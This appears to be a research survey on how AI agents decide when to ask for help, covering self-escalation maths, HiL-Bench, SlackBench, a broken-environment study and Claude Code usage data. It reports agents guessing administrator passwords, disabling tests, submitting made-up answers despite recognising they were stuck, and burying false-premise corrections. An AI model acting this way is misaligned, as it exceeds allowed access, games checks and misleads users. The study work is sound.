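An agent could distinguish an ambiguous request from a gap in its own knowledge by listing the possible readings of the request and sampling several answers for each. Answers that differ between readings would suggest ambiguity, while answers that differ within one reading would suggest a lack of knowledge. This works only if the list includes the reading the user intended.

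| Signal | Lack of knowledge | Ambiguity in the request | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Detects it, mixed with uncertainty about wording | Detects it only if the model considers several readings | Confident errors |
| Disagreement between samples | Detects it | Detects it only if the samples use different readings | The same error in every sample |
| P(True) and stated confidence | Detect it if well calibrated | Detect it only if the model also questions its reading of the request | Overconfidence |
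| Learned estimate of success | Detects it in tasks like those in its training data | Detects it only if that data included ambiguous requests | New kinds of task |

A search or a stronger model may supply a missing fact, but only the user can say what they meant by "quick". KnowNo's question about the two bowls also needed an answer from the user.

### A running estimate of success

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) describes Bayesian self-escalation, a method that uses a learned estimate of success to decide when a small model should hand a task to a larger one, with no person involved. The method updates the estimate while the small model is still writing its answer.

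Let B_t be the estimated probability, after step t, that the small model's finished answer will be correct. Each step produces a signal e_t, such as the entropy of the next token, and the update is

log(B_t / (1 − B_t)) = log(B_{t−1} / (1 − B_{t−1})) + λ(e_t)

where λ(e_t) is the logarithm of how much more common the signal is in successful attempts than in failed ones. If B is 0.6, the odds of success are 1.5. A signal twice as common in failures halves the odds to 0.75, and B falls to 0.43. The designer learns λ from past attempts, so high entropy counts against success only as far as the data support it.

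Suppose each step costs κ, handing over costs γ, a wrong final answer costs L, and the larger model succeeds with probability q. If the only alternative to handing over now is to finish all T steps alone, the small model should hand over when

γ + (1 − q)L < (T − t)κ + (1 − B_t)L

which gives a threshold for B_t in closed form:

B_t < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

#### Why the one-step rule asks too early

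In Shaikh's main simulation, an answer has 40 steps, q is 0.9, γ is 0.15, κ is 0.002 and L is 1. The threshold therefore starts at 0.83 and falls to 0.75. Since the small model succeeds only 60% of the time, its chance of success starts below the threshold, and it hands over 62% of tasks after one token.

This rule leaves out the option of gathering more evidence before deciding. Suppose ten steps would show for certain whether the small model will succeed. The average loss is 0.25 if the model hands over at the start and 0.48 if it finishes alone regardless. Waiting ten steps adds a loss of 0.02. The model then finishes alone 60% of the time, with a further loss of 0.06, and otherwise hands over, with a further loss of 0.25. The average total is 0.156, so waiting is the best choice even though the new evidence leaves B unchanged on average.

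The optimal rule takes this into account by working backwards from the last step. At each step it compares the expected loss from handing over now with the expected loss from continuing and choosing again. Its threshold is only 0.02 to 0.08 for most of the answer and jumps to 0.75 at the end, when no more evidence can arrive.

| Rule | Correct answers | Compute cost per task | Tasks handed over |
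|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 60.1% | 0.080 | 0% |
| Larger model alone | 90.1% | 0.150 | 100% |
| One-step rule | 93.4% | 0.129 | 68% |
| Best constant threshold | 95.8% | 0.111 | – |
| Optimal rule | 96.0% | 0.111 | 40% |

The optimal rule clearly beats the one-step rule but hardly improves on a well-chosen constant threshold. The optimal rule needs no tuning, though, while Shaikh had to try many constants to find the best one. The last three rules outperform the larger model only because the simulation gives that model a 90% chance of success even on tasks the small model fails.

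#### Confident failures

Shaikh proves that, at the one-step threshold, using an estimate B̂ instead of the exact probability B increases the loss by at most L times the average of |B̂ − B|. To test the effect of bad estimates, Shaikh made some failing attempts produce the same signals as successful ones. Disguising 30% of failures this way reduced accuracy from 95.2% to 85.7% and the share of tasks handed over from 47% to 37%, although more tasks needed handing over.

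Shaikh concludes that calibration matters more than the decision rule, but this experiment mainly shows the effect of missing information. With 30% of failures disguised, an attempt that looks successful has an 83% chance of being a real success (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.12)). That is above the threshold, so even a perfectly calibrated model would finish most of these attempts alone. Only a signal that distinguished disguised failures from real successes would help.

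#### The test on real models

Shaikh also tested the idea on 257 short programming tasks, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model handing tasks over to a 7-billion-parameter one. The small model solved 62.3% of the tasks alone and the larger one 80.9%. The larger model solved 54 of the small model's 97 failures, so even perfect decisions about when to hand over could raise the success rate to only 83.3%.

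With a constant threshold of 0.5, the small model handed 37% of tasks to the larger model, on average 29% of the way through its answer. Together the two models solved 74.7% of tasks. A system that let the small model finish every answer before deciding whether to hand over the task needed about 43% more tokens for similar accuracy, because it didn't abandon failing answers early. These token counts treat all tokens alike, although a token from the larger model takes several times as much computation.

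As the answer grew, the estimate's probability of ranking a success above a failure rose from 0.51, about the same as guessing, to 0.76. The test covered one pair of models and one run, and did not use the optimal rule.

The same equations could describe requests to a person, with γ as the penalty for interrupting them. But q would vary, because people answer less carefully as requests accumulate. When the user's instructions are ambiguous, a person who knows what the user wants can also help in a way a larger model cannot.

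### HiL-Bench

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, first published April 2026) tests whether agents notice gaps that only a person can fill. It has 150 software tasks and 150 database questions that leading models could solve when they had all the information. Human annotators then removed or obscured three to five facts in each task. Of these *blockers*, 42% are missing information, such as how short a pit stop must be to count as quick. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, and 22% are contradictions, such as a question about northern Californian schools that names southern ones.

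A test of whether agents ask for help should use tasks whose answers they can't guess. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking. Agents can notice many gaps in a task only once they start working on it. On database questions, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers when it could explore the databases, but only 11% when it could just read the questions.

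The agent asks questions through a tool named ask_human, but another language model, Llama 3.3, answers in place of a person. Llama 3.3 compares each question with the list of blockers. If the question targets one, the model returns the missing fact. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". A person might give a useful answer to a broad question that the model rejects, but might also get tired of answering, which the model can't.

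#### Ask-F1

The main measure of asking combines two shares:

- precision, the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker;
- recall, the share of blockers that the agent's questions resolve.

Over-asking lowers precision and under-asking lowers recall. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves four of five blockers with 50 questions has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%. Its Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 14.5%, compared with an ordinary average of 44%, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything.

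The formula weights both kinds of error equally, regardless of how disruptive a question is or how much harm a mistake does. Because every task contains at least three blockers, the benchmark can't measure how often an agent would interrupt someone whose instructions were already complete.

#### Results in spring 2026

The main experiments used four models that were current at the time. A model passes a task if it succeeds in at least one of three runs.

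| Task and model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database questions** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 4.5 |
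| **Software tasks** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% | 4.7 |

Pass rates fall so far partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker. Suppose a task has four blockers, and the agent finds each with probability 0.61, independently of the others. It finds all four in 14% of runs. Over three runs, it has a 36% chance of finding all four at least once, which is close to Claude's 39% on database questions. The calculation doesn't fit every model. GPT-5.4 passed more database tasks than expected from its recall, probably because its useful questions were concentrated in a few tasks.

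The two GPT models mostly under-asked, failing to detect missing information and acting on wrong assumptions. In one task to find mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for all badges. Gemini over-asked on database questions, where almost two thirds of its questions were off target.

Claude often recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. It did this in 45% of the cases without ask_human in which it had pursued the wrong goal or made something up. There were only 20 such cases, and another language model classified them. Detecting uncertainty and acting on it therefore seem to be separate abilities.

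#### Newer models

These results are out of date. In early December 2026, the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* listed Muse Wonder at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%. These scores appear to be pass rates, since those for GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 nearly match their original pass rates. Some of the increase may come from changes to the test, because the score for the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, rose from 24% to 38%.

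If Muse Wonder solved every task once it had the missing facts, the same four-blocker calculation would put its recall at about 80%. But needless questions don't lower a pass rate, so the rate can't show whether newer models ask more selectively or just ask more.

Asking well is also a different skill from recognising that a question has no answer. *SlackBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the chat history, code and documents of research projects. In 48 of the questions, the answer was unavailable or the premise was false, and the agent had to decline and give the right reason. The table compares one recent model from each of six developers.

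| Model | HiL-Bench tasks passed | SlackBench questions correctly declined |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | 80% | 63% |
| Grok 4.7 | 76% | 57% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65% | 54% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 75% |
| GLM 5.3 | 58% | 71% |

The three models that did best on HiL-Bench did worst at declining, but the two benchmarks ran the models in different software, so small differences mean little. Li and colleagues found that GPT models often answered a question that had a false premise and corrected the premise only at the end, which would mislead a user who read only the first sentence. GPT-6 Astra did this on 25% of the 48 questions, compared with 8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

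### Enough evidence, but no request

An agent can also fail to ask when its own observations already show that it can't continue. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Knowing When to Stop* by breaking the environments of solvable programming tasks. In one condition, the agent could not edit the source code because another account owned the files. It could try to change the permissions, but once that failed, only a person could restore access.

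For each kind of fault, Chen and colleagues defined in advance what an agent must have seen to know that it needed help. Eight models then attempted the tasks with a limit of 80 steps. In every run, they could stop and report unfinished work. In half of the runs, they also had a tool for asking a person and instructions on when to use it. These figures are for faults that require outside help.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
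|---|---|---|
| Runs that gathered enough evidence | 98.6% | 99.1% |
| Average further actions after that point | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that stopped within ten steps of it | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Runs that reached a limit without stopping | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe attempt after it | 3.89% | 0.68% |

The agents had enough evidence to stop after about 7.5 steps in both conditions, so the tool and its instructions changed what the agents did with the evidence but not how quickly they found it. The unsafe attempts included guessing administrator passwords and disabling tests. All the unsafe attempts that Chen and colleagues detected under these faults came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

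The tool also caused some over-asking. In ten runs where the fault would have cleared after two failed calls, the agent asked for help too soon, without having saved any work. Nine of those runs came from GPT-5.6 Terra. The smaller Qwen3-Coder model under-asked, using the tool in only 19.7% of the runs that needed it.

For that model, Chen and colleagues added a monitor that recognises patterns such as a refused edit followed by a refused change of permissions, then reminds the agent to consider what work it can still do. On a separate set of tasks, the agent made requests in 42.5% of the runs that needed them, up from 16.3%. When a script repaired the environment after each request, the agent's completion rate on these tasks rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Performance on tasks without faults hardly changed.

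A well-timed request may still give the person too little information. The language model GPT-5.6 Terra judged 74.1% of the agents' requests sufficient for someone to act on. Nearly all the requests named the fault and the help needed, but 35.7% did not fully explain what the agent had already done or checked. GPT-5.6 Terra rated its own requests highest, although it was not told which model had written each one.

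### How training shifts the balance

Many tests used to develop language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of an answer then earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues argue that models learn to guess because developers optimise them for such tests. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely used benchmarks scored this way, including SWE-bench, which tests programming. The paper adds that people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones.

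Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of these benchmarks so that they no longer penalise a model for admitting uncertainty. Terven and colleagues use a scoring rule with this effect:

- a correct answer earns 1 − τ;
- a wrong answer loses τ;
- abstaining earns 0.

A model with probability p of being correct earns p − τ on average by answering, so it should answer only when p is above τ. This is Chow's rule with c = 1 − τ. If τ is 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85, so a model with a 70% chance of being correct loses 0.15 on average by answering.

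A reward can also score confidence directly. The model states a confidence c along with its answer and loses (c − y)², where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The average loss is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

which is smallest when c = p. A model with a 70% chance of being correct loses 0.21 on average if it states 70% and 0.30 if it states 100%. In principle, training with this penalty should therefore improve calibration. The incentive doesn't give the model the information it needs to estimate p, however.

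#### Training a model to abstain

Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with their answer-or-abstain reward, running each of four versions of the training three times. None of the changes they compared gave a consistent improvement. Each run used only 504 questions, so longer training might have worked better.

A separate answer selector worked better than the original model's calibrated P(True) score. The selector was a copy of the model with a small set of extra weights, trained on 8,000 question-answer pairs to predict whether an answer was correct. With the P(True) score, the model answered 20.2% of trivia questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. With the selector, it answered 30.9%, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong.

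On a second set of questions not used in training, the selector still beat the original score but earned less than a system that never answered. This is the distribution-shift problem again, because the threshold did not suit the new questions. Both sets contain factual questions with known answers, so the results concern lack of knowledge, not ambiguity.

#### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to ask better questions. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a new blocker and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. They trained it on 120 tasks of one type and tested it on 30 others.

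Ask-F1 and the pass rate both rose. Training on database questions also improved the model's Ask-F1 on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something about when to ask that isn't specific to either domain.

The reward is generous to over-asking, however. With four blockers in a task, finding a new one is worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55. A question with probability p of finding one is then worth asking if

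0.55p > 0.1(1 − p)

or when p is above about 15%. An agent could ask five needless questions for each useful one and still gain. Since every training task had blockers, the model also had no practice at leaving a complete set of instructions alone. A designer who wanted fewer interruptions could raise the penalty and add tasks in which no question is needed.

### How often coding agents ask in practice

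In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and recommends that other developers do the same. The paper also includes data from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic advises against rules that require a person to approve every action, because these could slow work down without making it safer. In its view, people need to be able to monitor an agent and intervene when necessary.

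In the study, a turn runs from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. The more experienced users also gave Claude more freedom, so they seem to have stopped checking each step and instead stepped in when something went wrong.

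Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, as one would expect if it asked more when it was less certain. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as a planning mode may affect how often it stops.

The study also used Claude to classify why each side stopped the work. The table gives the five most common reasons.

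| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To get test results or other diagnostic data | 21% | Claude was too slow, had stalled or was doing too much | 17% |
| To ask what an unclear request meant | 13% | They no longer needed help | 7% |
| To obtain credentials or access it lacked | 12% | They preferred to do the next step themselves | 7% |
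| To have an action approved first | 11% | To revise the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of Claude's stops were to clarify a vague request from the user, though offering a choice between approaches can also resolve an ambiguity. In some stops, Claude asked for things, such as credentials, that even a more capable model could not have worked out.

Users' interruptions give a rough indication of under-asking. If users interrupted 5–9% of turns, and 32% of those interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, then users supplied them in about 2–3% of turns. Claude could have prevented some of these interruptions by asking a question, but in others it had made a mistake that the user noticed. The figure also leaves out every mistake that users missed.
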